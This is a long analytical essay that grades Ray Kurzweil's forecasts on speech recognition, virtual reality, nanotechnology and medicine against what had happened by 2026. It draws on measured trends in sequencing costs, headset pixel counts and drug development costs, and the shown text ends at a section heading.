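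So the extrapolation of computing power didn't fail here, but Kurzweil lacked a measured link between power and accuracy, like the one chess programmers had between search depth and rating. Baidu's rule is such a link, but it came out 25 years after his forecast and applies only to the new method. It also suggests that hardware alone would have improved accuracy slowly. If the computing power available to a developer doubles every two years and all of it goes into training on more speech, a tenfold increase takes between six and seven years. Cutting errors by three-quarters would then take about eighteen years, but on Switchboard it took about five.

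Extrapolating the error rate would not have worked either, because the slow progress of the 2000s gave way to a sudden fall. Software was therefore the main limit on speech recognition accuracy, although the software that eventually worked could not have run on the computers of 1990.

### Speaking against typing

Once recognition was accurate, speaking was much faster than typing on a phone. Sherry Ruan and colleagues (2016), from Stanford, the University of Washington and Baidu, tested this with 32 people, half of them entering English and half Mandarin. Each person entered short everyday phrases on an iPhone, using both the on-screen keyboard and the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. They could correct the recogniser's mistakes by speaking again or by typing, and the time this took was included in the results for speech.

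Speech was 3 times as fast as the keyboard in English and 2.8 times as fast in Mandarin. The version the team published in 2018 gives 153 words a minute for speech and 52 for the keyboard in English, and 123 and 43 in Mandarin. In 2016 the team reported fewer errors with speech in both languages. The later analysis found that speech caused fewer errors during entry but left slightly more in the finished text, 1.3 percent compared with 0.8 percent for the keyboard.

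A similar experiment in 1999, the year Kurzweil's book was published, had the opposite result. Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues at IBM gave commercial dictation software to people who had not used it before. Copying a text took them more than twice as long by voice, at about 14 correct words a minute against 33 with a keyboard and mouse. They spoke quickly enough but spent most of the time correcting errors.

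The importance of repairs is easy to see with some plausible figures. Speaking at 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds a word, and typing on a phone at 50 words a minute takes 1.2. Dictation wins as long as corrections cost less than the difference:

break-even error rate = (typing time per word − speaking time per word) ÷ time per correction

If it takes ten seconds to notice and fix a wrong word, dictating on a phone is faster than typing only when fewer than 8 percent of the words are wrong. For someone who types 80 words a minute on a full-size keyboard, the limit is 3.5 percent. Good typists at desks therefore had little reason to switch to dictation until recognisers became very accurate, and they produced a lot of the text that Kurzweil expected people to dictate.

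### Why people kept typing

Ruan and colleagues gave their participants the words to enter. Most people who write also have to think of the words, which takes time whether they type or speak. In the IBM experiment, typing speed fell from 33 words a minute to 19 when people composed their own text, which implies about 1.3 seconds of thinking per word. Adding this to both times in the phone example gives 2.5 seconds a word for typing and 1.7 for speaking, so speech is about one and a half times as fast rather than three times. Kurzweil noticed the effect while dictating part of his 1999 book. He admitted that he wrote fewer than a hundred words a minute because he changed his mind a lot.

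Correcting errors remained a nuisance even after accuracy improved. According to a Scientific American article on phone typing, accents and poor sound made phone dictation unreliable, and users had to fix the mistakes by hand. Even in a quiet room with a headset, “bookmark it” and “book market” can be hard to tell apart. Later recognisers are better at using context to choose between such phrases, but users still have to check names, punctuation and anything unusual.

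Talking to a computer around other people can be embarrassing, and more computing power does little to change that. Hackaday's *Be Careful What You Ask For* (2025) discussed the trouble with voice control in shared spaces and considered whether each user might need a cone of silence or a way to speak silently. If everyone in an open-plan office dictated, the noise would disturb the workers and interfere with their microphones, and few people want to dictate a message about their health on a train. In a 2016 survey by the consultancy Creative Strategies, Americans mostly used voice assistants in the car or at home, and only a few percent did so in public.

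Dictation software, though imperfect, spread where people already spoke their text aloud. Doctors took it up early, and in his self-assessment Kurzweil mentions medical products from Nuance with 150 specialised vocabularies. Many doctors already dictated their notes for a typist to write up, often in a private office, so the software replaced the typist without changing the doctor's habit. Doctors also had a financial reason to switch, because transcription cost money.

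Many people also like talking into their phones when they don't have to turn the speech into text, but voice messages are a small share of what they send. WhatsApp reported in 2022 that its users sent 7 billion voice messages a day, about one-fourteenth of the 100 billion or so total messages a day it had reported in 2020.

### Assistants that could hear but not converse

Siri became part of the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon began selling its Echo speaker, with the assistant Alexa, in 2014. By the late 2010s people in many countries could ask a phone or a speaker for the weather, a song or a timer. This is fairly close to Kurzweil's forecast for 2009, that spoken interfaces would be precise but “narrowly focused” on particular tasks. Most of these assistants lacked the animated faces he had predicted, which seem to have been unnecessary.

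His forecast for 2019 required much more than this, because people can't do most of their computing by talking to a machine that can't follow a conversation. Knight (2019) profiled the language researcher Boris Katz in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*. Katz believed that the techniques of the time were not enough to make Siri or Alexa truly smart. Speech recognition was quite good by then, so understanding had become the part that lagged furthest behind.

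Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of writing how to continue a text, supplied much of that missing part within a few years. At first, OpenAI's voice mode for ChatGPT was a chain like the translating telephone, with one model to transcribe the user, another to compose a reply and a third to speak it. With GPT-4, the chain took an average of 5.4 seconds to answer. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, sound and images together. It could respond to speech in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation, and could also use tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

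### What is true now

The accuracy of speech recognition still depends on the setting. In July 2025 an Nvidia speech recogniser led a public ranking with an average word error rate of 5.6 percent across eight collections of English speech. It got about 1.6 percent of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10 percent in recorded meetings. Dictation at a desk is more like the audiobooks than the meetings, so accuracy is no longer the main obstacle for most purposes.

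Live translation is now common in consumer products. In August 2025 Google added live translation of spoken conversations in more than 70 languages to its Translate app. Apple brought live translation to its AirPods earphones the following month, starting with five languages. In early 2025 Amazon said there were 600 million Alexa devices and began replacing the old assistant with one based on language models.

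Medicine has moved past dictation to software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported that 7,260 of its doctors used such software in about 2.6 million visits between late 2023 and the end of 2024. It estimated that the software saved 15,791 hours, which is only about 22 seconds a visit, though doctors also said they could pay more attention to their patients.

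The table compares the forecasts with these developments. The arrival dates are approximate and depend on how widely people must use something before it counts as “common”.

| Forecast | Due | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcribes as accurately as people | 2009 | About 2016 for telephone conversations, seven years late |
| Phones can translate speech between many languages | 2009 | About 2016 at useful quality, seven years late |
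| People commonly use such translation | 2009 | Mid-2020s on a fairly generous reading, about fifteen years late |
| Spoken interfaces for routine tasks are everywhere | 2009 | Late 2010s, nearly ten years late |
| Deaf people commonly use live captions | 2009 | About 2019, when Google released a free captioning app, ten years late |
| People dictate most text | 2009 | Still false in 2026 |
| People mostly use gestures and speech to control computers | 2019 | Still false, unless touching a screen is a gesture |
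| People begin to have relationships with automated personalities | 2019 | Roughly on time |

The forecast about relationships did well partly because it said only that people would "begin" to have them with automated personalities. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had a large following in China before 2019, and Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, came out in 2017. The habit has since spread. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Many of these conversations are typed, so people adopted automated personalities while still using keyboards.

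Forecasts about what the software could do were generally seven to ten years late. The dictation forecast is more than seventeen years late, and neither of the regular delays that readers of the volunteer gradings suggested accounts for this, since both would have made it true in 2019. Investors clearly expect more use of speech. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Will Keyboards Go Away?*, a trade commentary from early 2026, reported that the voice company ElevenLabs had raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, more than three times its value a year earlier. Its author expected voice features to be everywhere soon but doubted that keyboards would disappear.

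Language models may settle the question of typing versus dictation in a way that Kurzweil's wording didn't allow for. He assumed that a person composes every word and then either types or speaks it. Someone who now types one line of instructions and gets back a page has neither typed nor dictated most of it.

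## Virtual reality and displays worn on the eyes

Kurzweil expected virtual reality and augmented reality to be part of daily life by 2019. In virtual reality, a computer replaces everything the user sees and hears with a simulated scene. In augmented reality, it adds images to the user's view of the real world. Unlike dictation software, glasses that show a virtual world have not become good enough for people to choose whether to use them, at least not in the form Kurzweil described. All five statements about 2019 that every volunteer called false are about virtual reality.

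### The forecasts and how Kurzweil defended them

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 some people would use eyeglasses with a tiny laser that draws images on the retina. The images would seem to hover in front of the wearer. He also predicted that games would routinely surround players with sights and sounds. In a 2005 talk quoted by IEEE Spectrum, he said that images written to the retina would provide “full-immersion virtual reality” by 2010. In his 2005 book, he promised it “at any time”.

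His forecasts for 2019 were much bolder. He predicted that people would routinely wear three-dimensional displays in their glasses or contact lenses. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* quotes his claim that this technology “exceeds the resolution of human vision”. Distant callers would seem to be in the room, and people could enter a booth for a “fully convincing” artificial sense of touch.

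Kurzweil defends the 2009 forecast by citing military headsets and the Vuzix Wrap 920, video glasses that imitate a 67-inch screen seen from ten feet away. Such a screen fills about 31 degrees of the wearer's view, measured corner to corner. The glasses are enough to support a forecast that such displays would exist, but their image is far too small to be immersive.

Kurzweil marked the 2010 forecast of full immersion "essentially correct", citing three-dimensional television and Microsoft's Kinect, which lets people control a game by moving their bodies. But Kinect is a sensor with no display, and a three-dimensional television doesn't surround the player with images. He thought games would make immersive eyewear common within a couple of years. The first widely sold headsets for computers and consoles arrived in 2016, and by 2017 the main manufacturers had given up on three-dimensional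 televisions.

A few users are enough to satisfy the wording of Kurzweil's forecast for 2009, but not his forecast for 2010, because nobody could have high-resolution immersion whenever they wanted, even if a few laboratories could provide it in a special room. For 2019 he wrote “routinely” and “widely used”, so prototypes would not be enough.

*Prediction*, a post for MIT alumni (Marcott, 2010), quoted a commenter who was willing to excuse a delay of a year or two in Kurzweil's dates and pointed to a contact lens with a built-in display at the University of Washington. The lens that the Washington team tested on a rabbit in 2011 had a one-pixel display.

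### How many pixels the eye needs

A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, so a display needs about 60 pixels per degree to look sharp. Both eyes together see about 200 degrees from side to side and 130 degrees from top to bottom:

pixels needed = (60 × 200) × (60 × 130) = 12,000 × 7,800 ≈ 94 million

That is as many pixels as eleven 4K television screens have. At 90 pictures a second, a common rate for headsets, the display has to show more than 8 billion pixels every second.

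This figure is rough, since the field of view isn't a rectangle, and probably too low for what Kurzweil described. Each eye needs its own picture, and the two views overlap by about 120 degrees. Counting the overlap twice brings the total to about 150 million pixels. Many people can also see finer detail than the standard eye test requires. In 2025 Maliha Ashraf and colleagues measured an average limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns. Matching that limit would multiply the total by about two and a half.

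The table compares this target with the first consumer Oculus Rift and some of the best headsets available by 2026. Prices are at launch, and the weights of the Apple and Samsung headsets exclude their separate batteries.

| Headset | Pixels, both eyes | Width of view | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift, 2016 | 2.6 million | About 90° | 470 g | $599 |
| Meta Quest 3, 2023 | 9.1 million | 110° | 515 g | $499 |
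| Varjo XR-4, 2023 | 29 million | 120° | 1,020 g | $3,990 |
| Apple Vision Pro, 2025 version | 23 million | About 100° | 750–800 g | $3,499 |
| Samsung Galaxy XR, 2025 | 27 million | 109° | 545 g | $1,799 |
| Display as sharp and wide as eyesight | 150 million | 200° | About 30 g, as glasses | – |

The best of these headsets have about a fifth of the pixels needed. Varjo's headset comes close to the target at the centre of the view, with 51 pixels per degree, but its picture is much narrower than human vision. In 2018, StarVR showed a headset with a 210-degree view, but the picture was coarse because it spread fewer pixels than the Quest 3 has over almost twice the width.

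The number of pixels per dollar rose about fourfold in the seven and a half years between the Rift and the Quest 3, and the Rift also needed an expensive computer. Someone extrapolating this trend could reasonably expect sharp headsets in the 2030s. But the width of the view grew by only about 20 degrees in the same period, because it depends on lenses, which improve much more slowly than chips.

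Drawing the picture for a headset is easier than displaying it. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, so a headset that tracks the eyes can draw that part sharply and the rest coarsely, a technique called foveated rendering. Drawing a 20-degree square at 60 pixels per degree and the whole view at 15 takes about 7 million pixels, compared with 94 million for the whole view at 60. This reduces the computing required by more than nine-tenths. The display still needs fine pixels everywhere, or a way to move them to wherever the wearer looks. Faster computers therefore solved the part of the problem that Kurzweil's curves covered, but not the display.

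### Getting the picture into a pair of glasses

The laser in Kurzweil's forecast would spare the wearer a bulky lens, because a very thin beam makes a sharp spot on the retina wherever the eye is focused. But the beam has to pass through the pupil, which is about three millimetres wide in good light and sits about ten millimetres in front of the point around which the eye turns. Looking 20 degrees to one side moves the pupil by more than three millimetres, so a beam aimed at its old position misses. Engineers can track the eye or supply several beams, but both make the glasses more complicated.

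Most see-through glasses instead use a waveguide, a thin sheet of glass or plastic that carries light from a projector in the frame to the eye by bouncing it between the sheet's two surfaces. Light stays inside only if it meets the surface at a shallow enough angle, which limits how wide a picture the sheet can carry. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses of 2025 weigh 69 grams and show one eye a sharp picture of 600 by 600 pixels, which covers less than 1 percent of the full field of view. The picture suits messages and directions, much as Kurzweil had described for 2009, but is too small to make a caller appear life-size in the room.

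Researchers had achieved some of the required features separately by the 2019 deadline. Kim, Stengel and colleagues, in *Matching Prescription & Visual Acuity*, demonstrated a 50-gram static prototype that looked like ordinary glasses and corrected the wearer's eyesight. They needed a second design to adjust resolution and focus to the wearer's gaze. The product Kurzweil predicted would have to combine all these features and show each eye a wide moving picture.

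Power is an even tighter limit. The Vision Pro's battery weighs 353 grams and lasts about two and a half hours, so sixteen waking hours would take more than six batteries, with a total weight of 2.3 kilograms. Ordinary glasses might have room for five grams of battery, which could supply less than a tenth of a watt all day. The Vision Pro uses about 14 watts, nearly 200 times as much. A phone in the wearer's pocket can do some of the computing, but then the glasses use power to receive the pictures. Batteries store only a few percent more energy per gram each year, so waiting for better ones helps far less than waiting for better chips.

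Contact lenses can use almost no power. Scientific American's *Computerized Contact Lenses Could Enable In-Eye Augmented Reality* reports that Babak Parviz, who led the Washington work, wanted to keep a lens to a few microwatts because there is no good way to remove heat from the eye's surface. A few microwatts is less than a thousandth of the small amount of power available to glasses. Mojo Vision's chief executive wore a test lens with a far better display in 2022, but the company suspended the project in early 2023 for lack of money.

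### Delay, focus and sickness

When someone turns their head, the virtual scene has to turn the other way at once, but the headset needs time to measure the movement, draw a new picture and light the pixels. If the head turns at a moderate 100 degrees a second, a delay of 20 milliseconds leaves the picture two degrees out of place, or 120 pixels on a display as sharp as eyesight. Developers reduced the problem by predicting the movement and shifting the finished picture just before displaying it. By 2016 they had largely solved it in good headsets, with help from faster chips and sensors made cheap by phones.

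Focus has been harder to fix. To look at something close, people turn their eyes inward and also change the shape of the lens in each eye. These two adjustments normally go together. In most headsets the eyes turn to suit each virtual object but have to stay focused at one fixed distance, often about two metres. Opticians measure focus in dioptres, which are one divided by the distance in metres:

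mismatch = (1 ÷ distance of the object) − (1 ÷ focal distance of the headset)

For a virtual book half a metre away, the mismatch is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 dioptres. Designers often try to keep the mismatch below about half a dioptre. It can cause blur, tired eyes and headaches, and adding pixels does not reduce it. Some prototypes can change their focus, but they need accurate eye tracking and either moving parts or extra layers of optics.

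Motion sickness also arises when a seated player walks through a virtual building and sees movement that the inner ear doesn't detect. Dimitrios Saredakis and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of headsets in 2020 and found that about 16 percent of participants dropped out on average. The rate depends heavily on what people do, and designers can lower it by letting players jump from place to place instead of gliding. A sharper display wouldn't remove the conflict between what players see and what the inner ear detects, and a more convincing picture could make it worse.

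Wearing a headset for a long time is unpleasant even without virtual movement. In 2022 Verena Biener and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 people worked for a week at a virtual desk and a week at a real one. In the headset they reported about 48 percent more eye strain and rated themselves 16 percent less productive. Two others quit on the first day, with symptoms that included nausea and migraine. The headset was cheap, and newer models are sharper, but most are no lighter.

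Kurzweil had cited the US Army's headsets to defend his forecast, but the Army had similar trouble. In a 2022 field test of a later design, built by Microsoft, most soldiers reported at least one symptom such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. The soldiers hadn't bought the headsets themselves, so a lack of consumer interest can't explain the problem.

### Why touch has no pixel

A screen can imitate nearly any colour with red, green and blue light because the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Every pixel is the same simple device, so manufacturers can make millions and keep shrinking them. Kurzweil wrote about touch in the same terms, predicting that the “resolution” of simulated touch would match or exceed that of human skin.

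A machine can't reproduce every skin sensation by mixing a few basic ones. Skin responds to pressure, stretching, vibration, heat and cold, and people recognise wetness from a combination of these. It also covers nearly two square metres, whereas a visual display has to reach only two pupils. The most advanced commercial gloves, made by HaptX, press on the skin at 135 points per hand and connect to an air compressor that the user can wear as a backpack.

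Force is a separate difficulty because a virtual table has to stop the user's hand, and a glove can't do that unless something holds the arm back. Kurzweil seems to have understood this, since he put his touch environment in a booth. But no one can predict from trends in chips when a booth will be able to reproduce the right force, texture and temperature on any part of the body.

Machines can imitate touch well when the user touches only one thing. Kurzweil correctly predicted that doctors would train in virtual reality with simulated touch by 2009. He cites simulators for keyhole surgery. In this kind of surgery, the surgeon feels the patient only through the handles of long instruments, so the simulator just has to push on the handles, which ordinary motors can do.

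### What people bought

The research firm IDC counted about 10 million headsets shipped in 2016, mostly cheap holders for a phone, and expected 99 million a year by 2021. Actual shipments in 2021 peaked at 11.2 million, helped by the $299 Quest 2, then fell to 8.8 million in 2022 and about 6.7 million in 2023. Another firm, Counterpoint, reported a further fall in 2024. *Global intelligent eyewear market surges as AR and smart glasses gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that demand for virtual reality headsets was still weak in the first quarter of 2026 and that companies were slow to replace old models.

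Lack of investment doesn't explain these figures. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about $84 billion between 2020 and 2025. Early in 2026 Meta cut jobs there, closed several game studios and moved money towards glasses. Apple launched the Vision Pro in 2024 at $3,499, and IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 of them that year. IDC expected shipments of only 45,000 in the last quarter of 2025, even with Christmas and an updated model.

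Smart glasses have sold much better. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) put shipments for the first half of 2026 at 4.2 million, up 127 percent from a year earlier. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, reported growth of 263 percent for the same six months. Analysts disagree about which products to count, and these choices can change growth rates a lot when the base is small. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) cites IDC's figure of 3.5 million smart eyewear shipments in the second quarter alone and reports the first decline in China.

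Almost none of these glasses fulfil Kurzweil's forecast, because 96 percent of those in Tang's count have no display. They take photographs, play sound and answer spoken questions. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reported that Meta had 94 percent of this part of the market. Rojas (2026), in *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses*, described similar glasses, the first that Warby Parker developed with Samsung and Google, which have a camera, microphones and speakers, and use a phone to reach Google's assistant. If the 96 percent also applied to Omdia's total, people would have bought about 170,000 pairs of AI glasses with displays in six months, less than one pair for every 40,000 people in the world.

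### Whether the devices or the demand failed first

The opposing view is that adequate devices existed and most people didn't want them. A Quest 2 cost less than many phones, worked without a computer and was good enough for games, exercise and meetings. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. Sales also fell even though the Quest 3 was sharper than the Quest 2 and about as heavy. When the pandemic gave people a strong reason to meet remotely, they mostly used ordinary video calls. On this view, people dislike being cut off from the room they are in, which a better screen wouldn't change.

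Weak consumer demand is a good explanation of why headsets remained a product for enthusiasts, and it may be most of the explanation for games. But people who stopped using a Quest 2 had tried a half-kilogram box with a narrow view and a fixed focus. Nobody could sell them light glasses that made a caller seem present, so they never had the chance to reject those. The soldiers and the people at virtual desks also had trouble with the devices, and consumer demand wasn't the issue for them.

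In 2010 no product provided the immersion Kurzweil had predicted, and in 2019 no laboratory had glasses or contact lenses with the resolution, field of view and comfort he described, so demand for such devices could not be tested. This suggests that extrapolating exponentials can mispredict what machines can do as well as how widely they spread. Computing power did grow enormously, which helped render images and reduce delay. But the devices also needed wide lenses, light batteries, adjustable focus and a way to reproduce touch, and Kurzweil had no comparable exponential trend for these.

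The success of glasses without displays fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Removing the display saves weight, power and money, and millions of people were then willing to wear a computer on their faces. Schoon (2026), in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular*, found that sales kept growing despite a backlash against Meta's glasses. But the buyers may have wanted only a camera and headphones. Horne reported that shipments of augmented reality glasses rose 449 percent in a year, from a low base. If people still prefer glasses without displays once those with displays are as light and cheap, the case that demand for displays is weak will be much stronger.

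## Nanotechnology and medicine: forecasts without a matching trend

Kurzweil had no exponential trend that covered lenses, batteries or touch for headsets, but he did have trends to work from in nanotechnology and medicine. The parts on chips were shrinking, and the cost of reading DNA was falling. He used the first trend to predict when machines would build objects molecule by molecule, and the second to predict when medicine would be transformed, but neither trend measured what he was forecasting.

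### From smaller chips to single atoms

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom, with their own computational controls. In 2010 he marked this prediction partially correct, pointing out that researchers could place individual atoms precisely and that the features on new chips were only about 30 nanometres across. He expected "full-scale nanoengineering", which would build everyday-sized objects from the molecular scale up, in the middle to late 2020s.

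Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, had explained the basis for the 2020s date. The key features of technology were shrinking about fourfold in each dimension every decade, so most electronic and many mechanical parts would measure less than 100 nanometres by then. That is the usual upper limit for nanotechnology, but a 100-nanometre part is still roughly 400 atoms wide, since neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart.

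The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the government's nanotechnology programme, extended the same trend to the atomic scale. The committee assumed that the smallest features in mass production would halve in size every five years. At that rate, which is the same as Kurzweil's fourfold shrinkage per decade, it calculated that industry would get from the 90-nanometre chips of the time to atomic dimensions in about 40 years, in the 2040s. But the committee doubted that the trend would last that long, because silicon transistors stop working as they approach the size of atoms.

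Chip making also works differently from molecular construction. A chip factory projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive polymer, develops the coating, and etches the silicon that the coating no longer protects. The process treats enormous numbers of atoms at once and doesn't control which atom bonds to which. When the committee wrote, the length of a 40-nanometre transistor part could be off by a few nanometres, or about a dozen atoms.

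### How a molecular factory would work

The engineer Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and the chemist influences the result by choosing the ingredients and conditions. Drexler proposed using a machine to hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot, a process he called mechanosynthesis.

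For example, a tool might carry a pair of carbon atoms. The machine presses the tool against a surface until the carbon bonds to the surface, then pulls the tool away. If the carbon's bond to the tool breaks before its bond to the surface, the carbon stays behind and the machine fetches another pair. In the letters printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler described a desktop factory in which small devices make small parts and conveyors carry them to larger devices that assemble the finished product.

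Drexler thought that each device could perform about a million operations a second. At one atom per operation, a single device would need 19 billion years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, whereas a trillion devices would need a week. Nobody could make a trillion devices one at a time, so the devices would have to copy themselves. One device would become a trillion after 40 doublings. This growth would be exponential, but it can't begin until someone has built the first device, so Kurzweil had no data on it from which to calculate a date.

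### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, was enthusiastic about nanotechnology but thought Drexler's machines were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms too, and that the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers, and that a machine only has to position the whole molecule because its atoms are already bonded to their neighbours.

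Smalley's better argument was that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way to produce the right one. Enzymes coordinate them by surrounding the reacting molecules with a large, precisely shaped group of atoms. But the enzymes that Smalley knew of needed water, and living things can't use them to make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler needed enzyme-like control on a dry surface in a vacuum, and Smalley suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work there.

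Drexler answered that a machine could do much of what an enzyme does by controlling the position of molecules. He argued that most unwanted reactions happen because the wrong molecules meet, and a machine can keep them apart. Engineers could also reject any reaction that proved unreliable and design products around the rest. Kurzweil sided with Drexler and added that some enzymes work without water.

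The disagreement was therefore about how many reactions a machine could perform reliably, which only experiments could settle. The National Research Council committee found the proposals hard to evaluate because so few of the key ideas had been demonstrated. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict such a factory's range of reactions, error rates or speed, though it didn't call the proposals impossible. Drexler could still be right in the long term, but the committee's conclusion made any specific date hard to justify.

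### What researchers can build in 2026

The most elaborate molecular structures so far assemble themselves in liquid. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape, about 100 nanometres across, by adding about 200 short strands that hold it in place. In 2012 Shawn Douglas and colleagues used a similar method to make a DNA barrel that opens and exposes its cargo only when it encounters the right combination of molecules on a cell. Read generously, this is an autonomous machine with its own computational controls, made three years after Kurzweil's date. Chemists have also made motors from single molecules, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines. None of these devices can copy itself or assemble large objects.

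Drexler's dry method has recently begun to work on a very small scale. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. The researchers stood tool molecules upright on one silicon surface and lowered a second, hydrogen-coated silicon surface onto them. They had removed two hydrogen atoms from the coating to expose the silicon underneath. The tools left a pair of carbon atoms at the exposed spot in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). The researchers placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and in other experiments joined two pairs into a chain of four atoms.

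In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead, the kind of wrong reaction Smalley had warned about. The team then made a tool that held its carbon more firmly, with slightly shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the original's one germanium atom. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

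These results count against Smalley's view that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in liquid. Drexler was right that engineers can choose tools and surfaces that favour the reaction they want. But only a few reactions have been proven so far, and the experiments with carbon took place at −269°C.

Errors are also far too common for manufacturing. At a 93 percent success rate, nine placements have about an even chance of all succeeding, while a hundred have less than one chance in a thousand. A diamond cube 100 nanometres wide contains roughly 180 million atoms. To have an even chance of building it from pairs of atoms without a mistake, a machine could fail only about once in 130 million placements. It could fail more often if it could find and repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues have taken a first step towards such repair by picking up stray silicon atoms.

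Going from the 18 atoms in the X to a gram of carbon would take about 71 doublings. To get there by the end of 2029, researchers would have to double the number of atoms in their structures roughly every two and a half weeks. Self-copying machines might multiply that fast, but nobody has built one.

Drexler would probably blame part of the delay on a lack of effort. He wrote in 2003 that the belief that molecular manufacturing was infeasible had held back American work on it, and that the field needed a coordinated engineering programme. He may be right, since chip makers had a shared roadmap and paying customers, and molecular manufacturing had neither. But that difference is another reason the chip trend was a poor guide to when molecular manufacturing would arrive.

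### Cheaper genomes and more expensive drugs

Kurzweil based his medical forecasts on the falling cost of sequencing DNA, or reading the order of its chemical letters. He wrote in 2010 that the cost per letter had halved every year since 1990. He argued that biologists now had "the software of life", so they could design treatments on computers instead of finding them by accident. In his view, medicine had become an information technology, and its methods would be "a million times more powerful for the same cost in 20 years". Twenty yearly doublings give a factor of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

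Sequencing did become much cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022, which means the cost halved roughly every 14 months. Much of the fall came between 2007 and 2012, when laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Progress has been slower since Kurzweil made his forecast. A genome cost about $30,000 in late 2010, so a millionfold improvement by 2030 would bring the cost down to three cents.

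The cost of developing new drugs has risen. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). They found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Think Insights' *Eroom's Law*. At that rate, drug output per dollar would have fallen by about four-fifths between 1990 and 2010, while sequencing, by Kurzweil's figures, became a million times cheaper. So he already had twenty years of evidence that cheaper sequencing didn't quickly make drugs cheaper to develop.

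The decline may have stopped since then. *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a blogger's calculation from public data, finds a low of about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars between 2012 and 2015, followed by a slight rise. But *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) still puts the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which follows large drug companies, gives a lower cost, but it has more than doubled since 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, about the average for the previous five years. The US Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects approvals to stay at about 44 a year for the next 30 years.

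| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | $95 million (2001) | $500 (2022) | About 190,000 times cheaper |
| Cost of developing a drug, by Deloitte's estimate | $1.19 billion (2010) | $2.67 billion (2025) | 2.2 times as expensive |
| Novel drugs approved by the FDA each year | 38 (average since 2007) | 46 (2025) | About a fifth above average |

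A count of drugs is only a rough measure of medical progress, because one good drug can matter more than ten minor ones. Kurzweil cited death rates instead. The US death rate from heart disease fell by 19 percent between 1999 and 2006, and the rate from cancer by 11 percent between 1999 and 2007. These gains are valuable, but they amount to 1 to 3 percent a year, and he attributed some of them to better imaging.

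### Why trials still take years

Before a company can sell a drug, it has to test the drug in people, usually in three phases. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Deloitte reports that third-phase trials took 12 percent longer in 2024 than the year before. Faster computers can't shorten trials much, since a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to last five years.

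Some critics blame the FDA. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *2025 Data Highlights FDA Failures* notes that the number of experimental drugs in trials rose from about 11,000 to more than 14,000 while approvals stayed level. But the FDA now reviews applications much faster. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 10 months since 2012, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time* (2025). The amount of evidence the FDA demands may still add to the delay. Another explanation is that researchers found the easiest drugs first.

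The effect of speeding up one stage depends on how much of the total it accounts for:

new total ÷ old total = (1 − share) + share ÷ speed-up

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, four of them before human trials. Doing the work before trials a million times faster would still leave eight years, so the whole process would be only one and a half times as fast. The same calculation applies to costs.

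AI has so far followed this pattern. Think Insights credits it with shortening some early research and getting several drugs into trials sooner, but finds no broad and lasting reversal in costs. In about 18 months, for example, Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a target and a candidate drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Human testing began in late 2021. In 2025 the company published encouraging results from a twelve-week trial with 71 patients, but they were too limited for approval.

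### Inputs, results and Kurzweil's defence

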